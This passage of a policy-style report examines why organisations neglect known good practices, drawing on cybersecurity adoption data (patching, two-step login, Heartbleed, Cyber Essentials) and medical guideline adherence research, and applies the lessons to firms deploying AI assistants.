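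The firms were volunteers too. The consultancy telephoned 66, and 49 of them turned down or didn't take up free help worth a quarter of a million dollars. Those that gave a reason mostly said they didn't need it, or it would take too much of their senior managers' time, about a day a week. A free programme for AI deployers would probably also attract firms that already suspect they have a problem. The consultants also scored the practices they had been paid to introduce, though the economists checked by visiting the factories about every other month.

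The consultants were also teaching methods that had been standard abroad for decades, and they knew what a well-run weaving plant looked like. Teachers of AI monitoring have less guidance because, as Rao and colleagues found, there are no trusted standards for the methods. An Indian plant could keep the same maintenance routine for eight years, but in that time an insurer whose models last 21 months each would have to retest after four model changes.

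## Why do known security measures go undone, and what gets them done?

The owners of the Indian weaving plants had never heard of about a quarter of the practices their plants lacked. Ignorance is a smaller part of the problem in computer security, where governments have given the same basic advice for years: install updates, back up data, protect accounts with more than a password, and plan for a break-in.

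### How far have the basics spread?

The best recent figures come from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 2,112 businesses for DSIT between August and December 2025. In the table, medium businesses have 50 to 249 employees, and most of the businesses in the first column have fewer than ten.

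| Measure | All businesses | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backs up its data | 88% | 95% | 90% |
| Requires two-step login for its network or applications | 47% | 79% | 90% |
| Has a policy to install security updates within 14 days | 34% | 56% | 73% |
| Assessed its security risks in the past year | 30% | 62% | 72% |
| Keeps a list of critical assets | 29% | 59% | 70% |
| Has a formal incident response plan | 25% | 57% | 76% |
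| Reviews the risks from its immediate suppliers | 15% | 30% | 48% |

Firms can buy the most common measure, nightly cloud backup, ready-made, and it needs little further thought. The less common measures require somebody to work out which of the firm's systems matter most, who does what in an emergency, and which suppliers could let an attacker in. A plumber with two employees hardly needs a written list of assets, but the gap in adoption also exists among medium firms, a group that includes our 200-person insurer.

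Figures from elsewhere in Europe look similar. Data from Spain's national statistics office (INE) show that 90% of firms with 10 to 49 employees take at least one security measure, compared with 99% of those with 250 or more, but only about a third of firms use two-step login. Across the EU in 2024, 84% of enterprises required strong passwords and 79% kept a backup in a separate place, according to EU Reporter's *93% of EU businesses apply ICT security measures* (2024).

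Survey answers about security depend heavily on how exact the question is. In 2019, 87% of EU enterprises told Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, that they kept their software up to date, while only 34% of British businesses had a policy of installing updates within 14 days. The surveys differ in country, year and firm size, but a firm with no deadline and no checks can also honestly believe it is up to date. The same may be true of a deployer that tells a survey it "monitors" its AI.

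Neglecting basic security measures has become more dangerous. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes its judgement that established good practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. None of the weaknesses was new, but the agents searched for them faster, more thoroughly and more cheaply than a person would. The NCSC may be inclined towards this conclusion because part of its job is to promote good practice, and it can only judge the attacks it knows about. It warns that today's tools are noisy and that later ones may be harder to detect.

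Software makers are finding more flaws too. Large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, according to Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, quoted in Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The maintainers of Linux, the operating system on many of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand in a month. The NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* tells organisations to prepare for more. An IT team of five that reviews and installs each update by hand will probably fall further behind.

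### Too much advice, and too little reason to follow it

Security experts give people far more advice than anyone could follow. For *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*, Redmiles, Warford and colleagues (2020) collected 1,264 documents and found 374 separate recommendations in them. They asked 41 professional security experts and 1,586 members of the public to rate the recommendations. The experts thought 89% would help, and placed 118 recommendations among the "top 5" things a person should do. The public put 146 in their top three. The two groups' priorities had little or nothing in common.

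The count of 118 is partly a result of the method. Three experts rated each recommendation, so each expert saw about 27 of the 374 on average and nobody had to rank the whole list. Redmiles and colleagues also left out advice written for corporate IT departments, which may be better organised. Still, most people found most of the advice fairly easy to understand and act on, so they needed someone to tell them which five things to do first, and clearer writing would not solve that problem.

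Official guidance also often fails to prompt action. In the British survey, 58% of businesses recalled at least one government campaign or guide when prompted, and 38% of those, or about 22% of all businesses, had changed something as a result. Among businesses that had seen guidance, the share that did nothing rose from 39% to 46% in a year. Owners of small firms said the guidance seemed to be for bigger companies, and one had asked their grandchildren for advice instead.

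Wendy Nather, an industry analyst who had earlier run security for a Texas state agency, coined the phrase "security poverty line" in 2011 for the level of resources below which an organisation can't protect itself effectively, however willing it is. An organisation below the line lacks expertise and any influence over its suppliers, as well as money. DSIT found that in small businesses the person most responsible for security was often a general office manager. One medium-sized business bought a new customer database even after pointing out that it had no two-step login.

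Nobody has worked out where the line lies, and poor security alone doesn't prove that a firm is below it. But the phrase describes a real difference between a firm that neglects security because it has other priorities and one that couldn't do better if it tried. Advice might help the first firm, but the second needs somebody else to do the work.

Many firms also have little reason of their own to care about security. Among businesses that had noticed a breach or attack, the median reported cost of the most disruptive one was £0, and only 5% reported a cost of £4,000 or more. The benefit of security measures is hard to see, as Rogers found with other kinds of prevention, even though an attack can occasionally close a company.

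### What happens after a warning?

In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. Anyone could use the flaw to read pieces of a server's memory, including passwords and sometimes the secret key that proves a site's identity. A corrected version came out the same day, and newspapers around the world covered the story.

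A team led by Zakir Durumeric at the University of Michigan scanned the internet repeatedly in the following weeks. They estimated that between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted sites had been vulnerable at the start. Two days after the disclosure, about 11% of the encrypted sites among the world's million most popular were still vulnerable. Patching stalled after about two weeks, and 3% remained vulnerable almost two months after the disclosure.

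Many owners also fixed only part of the problem. The update stopped further leaks, but an attacker might already have copied the secret key, so the owner needed to create a new key and replace the site's certificate, the file that proves its identity. In the month after the disclosure, owners updated 73% of the vulnerable sites but replaced the certificates on only 10%. Of the sites with new certificates, 14% kept the old key, so an attacker who had copied it could still use it. Installing the update meant running a command, but replacing the key and certificate required somebody to understand what the flaw had exposed.

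Three weeks after the disclosure, Durumeric's team then emailed the people responsible for a randomly chosen half of the networks that still had vulnerable machines, and waited before emailing the others. Eight days later, 39.5% of the machines in the first group were safe, compared with 26.8% in the second. The emails therefore raised the repair rate by nearly half, but about six in ten machines in the first group were still vulnerable.

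Later experiments showed more about where warnings fail. In 2016 Ben Stock and colleagues tried to alert the owners of about 44,000 vulnerable websites. Only 2,064 of the 35,832 reports they sent (5.8%) reached anyone. About 40% of people who read a report fixed the fault, but a month later three-quarters of the sites were still open to attack. Another team, led by Frank Li, found that detailed messages sent directly to a network's listed contact worked best, but most recipients still did nothing and reminders made no difference.

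The best results came from Germany in 2021, when Max Maass and colleagues wrote to website owners whose visitor statistics were set up in a way that broke privacy law. A paper letter from a legal research group, which presented the fault as a legal problem, got 76.3% of owners to fix it. An email from computer scientists, which presented it as a privacy problem, got 33.9% to do so, and 9.2% of owners who received no message also fixed it. The fault was easy to repair, and the researchers supplied a free tool for checking the repair. A developer's notice about a retiring model would probably do more good if it came from somebody the deployer trusts, stated the consequences and included a way to check the result.

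A large company with a good policy can fail too if nobody confirms that its policy and equipment work, as happened at Equifax, a credit-reporting company. In March 2017 the US government warned of a flaw in Apache Struts, a tool for building websites. Equifax emailed its staff to install the fix within 48 hours, but its scan failed to find the machine that needed it. Attackers got in through that machine in May and took the records of about 147 million people. Equifax's monitoring equipment should have shown the theft in progress, but it couldn't inspect encrypted traffic because a certificate had expired many months earlier. The company noticed the attack in July, when somebody renewed the certificate.

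### Default protection

Website owners who wanted encryption used to have to buy a certificate, prove they owned the site, install the file correctly and repeat the process when the certificate expired. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that opened to the public in December 2015, issues free certificates and lets software request, install and renew them. Many web hosts built this in, so a small business's website could be encrypted without its owner knowing what a certificate is.

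When Let's Encrypt opened, web browsers loaded about 40% of pages over an encrypted connection. By February 2020, they loaded 81% that way. At that point Let's Encrypt served about 192 million websites with 13 full-time staff and an annual budget of around $3.35 million, or less than two cents per site.

Let's Encrypt was only one reason encryption spread across the web. Google had given encrypted sites a small advantage in its search results since 2014, and from 2018 its browser labelled other sites "not secure". Large sites, which account for much of the traffic, could afford certificates without Let's Encrypt. But pressure from browser makers would have achieved much less if small sites had still needed to pay for certificates and install them by hand.

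Two-step login, which asks for something besides the password, such as a code from a phone, followed the same course. For years suppliers made it optional, and few people used it. In 2022 only about 16.5% of active users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had turned it on. When GitHub required it of people who contribute code, about 95% of those notified complied. Google switched it on for 150 million people in 2021 and reported that break-ins among them fell by half. Microsoft reported that organisations using its default security settings, which include two-step login, had 80% fewer account break-ins than its customers overall.

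Google and Microsoft reported these figures themselves. Google began with accounts that already had a phone number or other backup on file, whose owners were probably more careful than average, and Microsoft first applied its default settings to new customers, who may differ from existing ones. But Google chose which accounts to enrol rather than relying on the keenest users to sign up, and halving break-ins across 150 million accounts is a large effect for a change that required little effort from anyone.

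Defaults may also explain part of the latest rise in two-step login among British businesses. The share that require it rose from 40% to 47% in a year, and from 35% to 43% among those with fewer than ten employees, while the share that train staff stayed at 19%. DSIT doesn't give a cause, but suppliers can change the settings of thousands of small firms within a year without those firms training anyone.

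### A short list with a certificate

Unlike the 374 recommendations, Cyber Essentials, which the UK government launched in 2014, asks for only five things: firewalls, secure settings, control over who can log in to what, protection against malicious software, and prompt updates. To get the basic certificate, an organisation pays a few hundred pounds and answers a questionnaire, which an assessor reviews. A stricter version, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds a technical test by an outside assessor.

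The five controls seem well chosen. Researchers at Lancaster University took 200 flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet with ordinary tools, and judged that the controls would stop or partly stop well over nine in ten of them. But uptake has been slow. After more than a decade, 5% of businesses hold the certificate, up from 3% a year earlier. The share rose from 21% to 35% among large businesses, and from 5% to 12% among small ones, with 10 to 49 employees. Only 17% of all businesses have heard of the certificate.

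More businesses report having the controls than hold the certificate, with 24% reporting measures in all five areas. That share was 29% in 2020/2021, so the scheme has not visibly raised the general standard. Some firms can't comply. One large manufacturer told interviewers that its machines depend on old software that would not meet the requirements.

Careful organisations are more likely to choose to adopt the Cyber Essentials controls, so the government's often-cited statistic that organisations with the controls make 92% fewer insurance claims may overstate their effect. Suppose the certificate does nothing, and careful firms make a claim in 1% of years and careless firms in 5%. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 20% of the others are, certified firms will claim in 1.4% of years and the others in 4.2%, so the certificate will appear to cut claims by two-thirds.

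This kind of selection could explain the whole 92% only if careless firms made claims at least 12.5 times as often as careful ones. That seems unlikely, so the controls probably prevent some claims. Certified firms might also differ from uncertified ones in size or line of business, and the government's 2024 evaluation relied largely on organisations' self-reports. A better test would compare firms whose customers forced them to certify with similar firms whose customers didn't.

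Certificates can also change behaviour by giving organisations a financial reason to meet a standard. Several organisations said they needed one to get affordable insurance or because clients kept asking. One charity had never found the standard very useful, but was considering the stricter version, Cyber Essentials Plus, as "a means to an end". Adoption that exists only on paper often starts this way, although the technical test in Cyber Essentials Plus makes it harder to get the certificate without doing the work.

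### Deadlines for known flaws

Researchers now publish tens of thousands of software flaws a year, and attackers use only a small fraction of them. In November 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began publishing a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and ordered civilian federal agencies to fix each one by a set date, usually within two weeks for recent flaws. Agencies therefore don't have to judge which flaws matter, and they can't leave the fixes until later. CISA also scans agencies' systems from outside, so it can detect some unfixed flaws itself.

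In 2024 Bitsight, which rates organisations' security by scanning them, found that across more than a million organisations the median flaw listed by CISA took 174 days to fix, and the median unlisted flaw took 621. Listed flaws tend to be more serious and better known, and CISA lists only flaws that have a clear remedy, so organisations would have fixed them faster even without the listing.

Bitsight found that federal agencies were over 50% more likely than other organisations to fix the same flaws by CISA's deadline, which was only a suggestion for those outside government. The order seems to have had a real effect, though agencies also get scans and help from CISA. Most organisations outside government missed the deadlines, and even an agency that fixes flaws quickly can be too slow to stop an attacker whose software tries a new flaw within hours.

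### Demands from large customers

Only 11% of British businesses require their suppliers to hold any security certificate, and 3% require Cyber Essentials. But among large businesses, the share requiring some certificate rose from 21% to 41% in one year, and the share requiring Cyber Essentials rose from 10% to 26%. The survey included only 155 large businesses, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

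The best-known British example is St. James's Place, a wealth manager that sells through more than 2,000 small advisory firms. It required all of them to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and reported that security incidents among them fell by 80%. Because every firm had to take part, the drop can't be explained by more careful firms choosing to get certified. But the figure compares the same firms before and after, so other changes in those years, such as other help from head office, could have contributed. A company that has just had a bad run of incidents is also likely to have fewer the next year, even if it changes nothing.

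Payment cards provide a longer record. Card companies require businesses that handle card numbers to meet a common security standard, and assessors check them every year. Verizon, which carries out many of these assessments, found that 55.4% of the organisations it examined in 2016 had kept up every requirement between annual checks, compared with only 27.9% in 2019. Firms could pass an assessment and then let the practices slip, much as the Indian plants did after the consultants left.

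| Remedy | Best available result | Compared with | What the organisation still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default protection | Break-ins halved among 150 million accounts that Google enrolled | Before the change | Almost nothing |
| Short certified list | 92% fewer insurance claims | Organisations without the controls, which differ in other ways | Put five controls in place and keep them there |
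| Deadlines for known flaws | Federal agencies over 50% more likely to fix on time | Organisations that face no penalty | Find every affected machine and update it |
| Demands from large customers | 80% fewer incidents at one company's partners | Before the change | Whatever the customer checks |

None of these results comes from a randomised trial, so the sizes in the table aren't directly comparable. The experiments in this field test warnings, probably because researchers can send emails without anyone's permission but can't impose deadlines. The last column of the table is a better guide than the sizes, because remedies that leave less for the organisation to do have reached far more organisations.

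### When customers misread their share of the work

Companies that rent computing power from a cloud provider divide the security work with it. Amazon, the largest provider, calls its own part security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, the machines and the software that divides the machines among customers. The customer handles security "in" the cloud, which covers who can log in, what each account may read, and which files are public. The division depends on the product. A customer that rents a bare server has to update its operating system, while one that rents finished software doesn't but still decides who has an account.

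Customers often get their share of security wrong. In 2019 an attacker took data on about 106 million people from Capital One, an American bank that stored it with Amazon. The bank had misconfigured a firewall and given it permission to read far more files than it needed. Amazon's part of the system worked as intended. A US regulator fined the bank $80 million. Capital One had plenty of money and engineers, so a security poverty line can't explain the breach.

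In 2024 attackers used stolen passwords to enter customers' accounts at Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses data. About 165 organisations were potentially affected, including Ticketmaster and AT&T. Snowflake offered two-step login but didn't require it, and the accounts the attackers entered didn't use it. Some of the passwords had been stolen years earlier and never changed.

Both providers later made their default settings safer. Since 2023, Amazon has blocked public access to new file stores unless the customer deliberately allows it, and since October 2024, Snowflake has made two-step login the default for people using new accounts. The contracts had always set out who was responsible for what, so clarifying them would probably have helped less than making it harder for customers to make the mistake.

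The British interviews show the same confusion on a smaller scale. Some organisations assumed that a supplier encrypted their data but weren't sure. A company that houses other firms' computers disclaimed responsibility for what its clients run on them: "It could be unspeakably awful, but it's not our business." An insurer with a claims assistant has to divide the work among at least three parties, and the protection a developer builds into its model may encourage the insurer to think that somebody upstream has covered the flood clause too.

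### A patch is the same for everyone

A software maker writes a patch once, and every customer installs an identical copy. The insurer needs a test set based on its own contracts, which no other company has. If 1,000 insurers each spent 100 hours writing their first test cases, the total would be 100,000 hours, or nearly 60 years of full-time work for one person. Insurers could reuse very little of each other's work, so no equivalent of Let's Encrypt could do it for two cents each.

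Outsiders can also see whether a site has installed a patch. Durumeric's team tested millions of servers without asking anyone, and CISA and Bitsight rely on the same method. An internet scan can't detect an insurer's assistant wrongly refusing storm damage claims. A researcher could pose as a customer, but would need a policy and knowledge of what it covers to recognise a wrong answer. Security teams also get feedback from attackers, because somebody will eventually try to exploit a weakness. An insurer gets no such feedback when a policyholder believes the assistant's mistake.

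But security also requires local work, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. Installing a patch can break something, as the manufacturer with old machines knows, so a careful IT team tests it on its own systems first. Deciding which files a firewall may read takes local knowledge, and Capital One failed at this. In the British survey, this local work lags behind. If the same pattern holds for AI, deployers will take up whatever a supplier can hand over finished and be slow to do the rest.

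A software firm could build logging and an off switch into every AI assistant, require two-step login for the people who edit the assistant's instructions, and limit the assistant's access to customer records. Experience with two-step login suggests that the firm should switch such settings on from the start and let customers object.

Official advice on AI agents still leaves most of the work to the deployer. The NCSC asks organisations to work out how someone could misuse an agent, watch for unusual behaviour and plan for failures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. This advice is sensible, but tasks like these come near the bottom of the British table. Among businesses that use AI or are considering it, 24% have security practices to manage its risks, and 31% have no plans for any.

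A short certified list for AI deployers could help with the local part, up to a point. An assessor who knows nothing about insurance could check that a named person owns the assistant, that staff have rehearsed switching it off, and that they read a sample of conversations each month and rerun a test set after every model change. But the assessor could not tell whether the test set contains the right questions. To judge that, the insurer would need a reviewer who knows insurance, perhaps from a trade association or another insurer, and the review would cost far more than a few hundred pounds.

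## What has brought medical care closer to clinical guidelines?

A clinical guideline sets out how to treat a condition, based on trials where they exist. Doctors usually accept the guidelines their own profession writes, and they have the kind of training that most AI deployers lack. Medicine therefore gives an idea of how far a practice spreads among people who are skilled and mostly willing to adopt it. Medical researchers have also run hundreds of randomised trials of ways to change what doctors do, whereas the experiments in computer security tested little except warnings.

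### How much recommended care do patients get?

In the best-known measurement, *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States* (McGlynn, Asch and colleagues, 2003), researchers telephoned adults in 12 metropolitan areas and asked permission to copy their medical records for the previous two years. Nurses checked the records of 6,712 people against 439 indicators of good care, such as whether heart attack patients got aspirin. On average, people received 54.9% of the care the indicators called for.

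The share of recommended care that patients received depended heavily on the kind of work involved. Patients got the recommended drugs 69% of the time, but recommended advice, such as to quit smoking if they had lung disease, only 18% of the time. People with cataracts received 79% of the recommended care and people with alcohol dependence about 11%. Writing a prescription takes a minute and leaves a record, while talking with a patient about drinking takes much longer and may not change the patient's habits.

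The true average was probably somewhat higher than 54.9%, because doctors don't write everything down. Only 15% of elderly participants had a flu vaccination noted in any record, but 85% said they had received one. McGlynn and colleagues used patients' answers for some indicators, and thought that another method might have raised the scores by up to 10 points. They also had records for only 37% of eligible adults. Even at 65%, patients would have missed about a third of the care that experts agreed they needed.

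The overall rate seems to have changed little for years afterwards. *A randomized matched-pairs study*, a 2018 trial of advice to clinics on prescribing opioids, still put the rate at about 55%. Estimates differed when researchers counted different items. For example, older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme, received about 73% to 75% of recommended care between 2001 and 2008.

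*What is the rate of SGLT2-inhibitor prescriptions* found that in 2022 and 2023 no American health system it studied prescribed SGLT2 inhibitors, a newer class of drug for diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease, to more than 25% of the patients for whom guidelines recommend them most strongly. Clinicians follow older and simpler advice more often. *Performance Rates on Publicly Reported 2024 Adult Core Set Measures* reports that across 36 states in 2024, clinicians advised 73% of smokers on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, to quit, but discussed medication with only 51% and other methods of quitting with 45%.

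### Does research take 17 years to reach patients?

People who write about this gap often say that research takes 17 years to reach medical practice. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers that had measured delays in medical research. Three sources gave a figure of 17 years, but each had measured something different. Balas and Boren added up separate estimates for successive stages between original research and its use. Grant and colleagues traced advances in newborn care back through four generations of cited papers. A book on the drug industry gave 17 years as the longest time between discovering a drug and selling it.

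Balas and Boren's total is also less exact than it looks. One of the estimates they added was a range of 6 to 13 years, so their total could be anywhere from 17 to 23 years. Only one of the 23 papers followed a finding all the way into practice. Morris and colleagues suspect that the three figures agree partly because citation records and people's memories don't go back much further than that.

The average also covers very different cases. Experts took six years to recommend clot-dissolving drugs as standard treatment for heart attacks after there was enough evidence to support them. But doctors gave heart attack patients lidocaine, a drug meant to prevent dangerous heart rhythms, for 25 years with no evidence that it worked. A practice can spread too easily as well as too slowly. No trial has shown that reading 100 random conversations a month protects an insurer's customers, so its rapid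 adoption would not be good in itself.

### Why doctors who know a guideline don't follow it

In 1999 Michael Cabana and colleagues reviewed 76 articles containing 120 surveys to find out what stops doctors from following guidelines. They sorted the answers into seven barriers that affect a doctor's knowledge, attitudes or behaviour, according to *A cluster randomized controlled trial of a behavioral intervention*, a study of guidelines in Latin American maternity hospitals. The table gives an invented example of each barrier for a doctor whose patient smokes and for our 200-person insurer.

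| Barrier | The doctor | The insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: lack of awareness | Hasn't heard of the guideline | Doesn't know that anyone recommends local evaluation |
| Knowledge: lack of familiarity | Knows it exists, but not which medicines it recommends | Has downloaded a testing guide, but nobody has read it closely |
| Attitude: lack of agreement | Thinks it doesn't suit elderly patients | Thinks it was meant for technology companies |
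| Attitude: lack of self-efficacy | Doubts their own skill at counselling | Doubts that its handlers can interpret a test result |
| Attitude: lack of outcome expectancy | Expects the patient to go on smoking anyway | Expects the same number of complaints with or without tests |
| Attitude: inertia | Has always used the appointment for other things | Has always left such matters to the contractor |
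| Behaviour: external barriers | Has ten minutes and no clinic to refer the patient to | Can't get the full logs and has no handlers to spare |

Guidance documents deal mainly with the first two barriers and perhaps the third. The later barriers better explain the very low rate of counselling that McGlynn and colleagues found, since hardly any doctor is unaware that smoking is harmful.

Cabana's review doesn't establish which barrier matters most, because most of the surveys asked about only one kind and all of them relied on doctors to explain their own behaviour. Some departures from guidelines are good medicine. A patient may refuse a treatment or have several illnesses whose guidelines conflict, so nobody should expect doctors to always follow every recommendation.

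### What leaflets, reminders and feedback achieve

Cochrane, an international non-profit, publishes reviews that combine all the trials its reviewers can find on a medical question. Three of its reviews and one by a separate team cover the most common ways of getting doctors to follow guidelines. The gains in the table are in percentage points, so a gain of 4 means the share of patients who got the recommended care rose from, say, 40% to 44%.

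| Method | Evidence | Typical gain | How much it varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed guidelines and articles alone | 84 studies, 32 of them randomised | Median 4 | Middle half of results from 1 to 9 |
| Reminders on paper | 34 studies | Median 6.8 | Middle half from 3.8 to 17.5 |
| Reminders on screen | 122 trials | Mean 5.8 | Top quarter from 10 to 62 |
| Audit and feedback | 292 trials, of which 177 supplied the gain | Median 2.7, mean 6.2 | Middle half from 0 to 8.6 |

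The rows can't be ranked fairly, because the reviewers calculated their averages differently and the trials covered different kinds of care. But the usual gain is small in every row.

Printed material is the closest equivalent of a system card or a free testing guide. Cochrane's *Printed educational materials for healthcare professional practice and patient health* (2020) concludes that it probably changes what doctors do a little and makes little or no difference to patients' health. But *'It depends'*, a 2024 overview of 86 reviews, describes another review that found no effect on family doctors. In a Canadian trial mentioned in *Effect of an Educational Toolkit on Quality of Care*, family doctors who got a one-page summary of a guideline on angina, a heart condition, prescribed much as other doctors did.

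Reminders given to clinicians when they are deciding on care have brought it closer to guidelines. Cochrane's *The effect of automatically generated reminders delivered to providers on paper* (2017) reviewed studies in which a computer typically printed a note on the patient's chart, such as a list of cancer tests due that year. Reminders used alone raised recommended care by a median of 11 percentage points in 27 studies. Adding them to other measures, such as training, raised it by only 4 points in 11 studies.

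On-screen reminders have had the largest test, with 1.2 million patients. Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, found that a median of 39.4% of patients in the comparison groups received the recommended care. The average gain from reminders, 5.8 points, would bring that to about 45%, leaving most patients without the recommended care. One reason is that doctors often ignore the reminders. Healthcare Economist's *How often do clinicians use computerized clinical decision support systems?* describes a 2022 review in which clinicians used such tools only 34% of the time.

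Improvement was 4.8 points greater in trials where doctors had to give a reason for declining the advice, and 4.4 points greater where they could carry out the advice within the same tool. These are comparisons between different trials, so something else about those trials may explain the gains. Still, a software firm could easily build both features into a claims assistant. For example, before a new model goes live, the system could offer a button that runs the insurer's test set and ask anyone who skips it to type a reason.

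Changing what doctors do may barely affect patients' health. In the 30 trials that Kwan and colleagues could use to measure this, the share of patients who reached a target, such as a healthy blood pressure, rose by a median of 0.3 percentage points. Much of the reason is that reminders change the care of only a few patients, and the treatment helps only some of those. Suppose a drug cuts a patient's risk of dying from 10% to 8%, and reminders get it to 6 more patients in every 100. The reminders would then prevent about one death for every 800 patients. Likewise, if training gets 6 more deployers in every 100 to test their assistants, the number of customers harmed could fall by far less than 6%.

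### When feedback works better

Audit and feedback means measuring what a doctor does, comparing it with a standard and telling the doctor the result. The latest version of Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* was published in 2025 and covers trials published up to June 2020. Its median and mean are far apart because the median counts all 558 measured outcomes equally, while the mean gives more weight to larger trials and accounts for several outcomes coming from the same trial. A quarter of the outcomes showed no gain or got worse. The previous version, based on 140 trials, had a median of 4.3 points, according to *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods*.

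Feedback helped more where doctors had followed guidelines less closely to begin with. It also worked better when it covered the doctor's own patients rather than a whole team's and compared the doctor with the best performers. It also helped when the feedback came from a respected colleague the doctor already knew, was both spoken and written, and included a plan with specific advice. Comparing doctors with the average of their peers made no clear difference, perhaps because half of them learn that they are doing fine.

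Repeated feedback was unexpectedly associated with smaller effects, although the earlier review had found the opposite. Organisers may repeat feedback because a problem is hard to fix. Researchers didn't randomly assign most of these features, so Cochrane calls for trials to confirm their effects.

Feedback can also be combined with reminders. A trial in Catalonia compared 132 health centres that got both with 137 that got only monthly feedback. Staff who got both acted on about a fifth more of the recommendations, according to *Effectiveness of electronic point-of-care reminders versus monthly feedback*.

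### One checklist, two results

In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported the results of introducing a 19-item surgical checklist from the World Health Organization at hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The surgical team stops at set points to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether the patient has had antibiotics. After hospitals adopted the checklist, deaths within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*.

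Ontario then pressed all its hospitals to adopt a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after each of 101 hospitals adopted one, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance.

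A lack of data can't explain the disappointing result. If the checklist had cut deaths in Ontario by as much as it seemed to in the eight hospitals, there would have been about 400 deaths in the later period instead of about 690. The Ontario figures are still consistent with a reduction of up to roughly a fifth, which would be well worth having from such a simple measure.

Researchers disagree about the reason. In an editorial alongside the Ontario study, Lucian Leape, a surgeon at the Harvard School of Public Health, doubted that the hospitals were using the checklist nearly every time, as they reported, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. A nurse can tick all the boxes after the operation has started. In the eight hospitals, researchers were present and collected data on each patient, and the local teams had chosen to take part. Some people think the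 improvement there came from a change in how surgeons and nurses spoke to one another, which the checklist only prompted.

The other possibility is that the first study overstated the benefit. Haynes and colleagues had no comparison group, and they recorded only about 56 deaths before and 32 after. Most of the improvement came from the four hospitals in poorer countries. In the four hospitals in richer countries, which were more like Ontario's, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a drop that could be due to chance.

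Later studies have not settled whether the checklist helps. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* reviewed 25 studies and reached the conclusion in its title. Most of the evidence compares patients before and after the checklist was introduced, or patients whose teams did and didn't complete it. A stronger study in two Norwegian hospitals introduced the checklist to surgical departments in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. The overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant. The checklist probably helps when teams use it properly, but teams ordered to use it can end up adopting it only on paper.

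### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

Intensive care patients often need a catheter (a thin tube) in a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. In 2006 Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported on a programme in more than 100 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan. Staff followed five steps, including washing their hands, covering the patient with sterile drapes and removing catheters patients no longer needed. Nurses had the authority to stop a doctor who skipped a step. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months.

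England tried to repeat this between 2009 and 2011 in a programme called Matching Michigan. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports that infections in adult units fell by 60%, although units differed a good deal in how they detected, diagnosed and reported them. The units joined in stages, so Julian Bion and colleagues, who evaluated the programme, could check whether infections fell faster once a unit's staff had been trained. They found no such effect, and infections that patients had caught before reaching intensive care were falling at the same time. The evaluators concluded that the improvement was probably part of a wider trend, since English hospitals had been working on infections for several years under government targets.

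A useless programme can easily look effective when the problem it targets is already shrinking. If infections are falling by 20% a year, they will be 36% lower after two years even if the programme does nothing. AI deployers will face the same problem because the models they use keep improving. An insurer that trains its staff in January and moves to a better model in March will probably see fewer wrong answers by summer, and may credit the training.

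The Michigan study had no comparison group either, so some of the fall in infections could have been part of an existing trend. A later trial randomly assigned 45 American intensive care units to start a similar programme immediately or to wait. Infections fell from about 4.5 to 1.3 per 1,000 catheter days in the units that started immediately and from 2.7 to 2.2 in those that waited. The units that started immediately had more room to improve, but the result suggests that the programme can work in hospitals that do not already follow most of its practices.

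Doctors and nurses from the participating units led much of the Michigan work, met regularly and compared results. Researchers who observed the English units found that many staff saw the programme as one more instruction from the centre and thought they already did what it asked. It is unclear how much this difference mattered, because the existing trend left the English programme little to add.

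Daily upkeep may be the hardest part of such a programme to sustain. Padilla Fortunatti (2017), in *Impact of two bundles on central catheter-related bloodstream infection*, found that staff in an intensive care unit in Chile followed the rules for inserting a catheter 94.7% of the time, but the rules for its daily care only 62.9% of the time. For the insurer, insertion corresponds to testing the assistant before launch, and daily care to reading the alerts in the eleventh month.

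### How far do deployers resemble doctors?

Doctors train for years, need a licence to practise and can lose it, whereas a company can offer the public a claims assistant without passing any examination. If guidance and reminders improve doctors' adherence to guidelines by only a few percentage points, it would be optimistic to expect larger gains from companies without that preparation.

The same kinds of help might improve deployers' practice more than doctors'. Doctors have already gained what they can from training, so the trials measure only what a leaflet adds. Deployers start from a much lower level, and both feedback and on-screen reminders achieved more where the starting level was low. An insurer that has never tested its assistant could learn a great deal from its first 50 cases. However, the absorptive capacity research suggests that a firm with little background knowledge may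 not be able to use the help.

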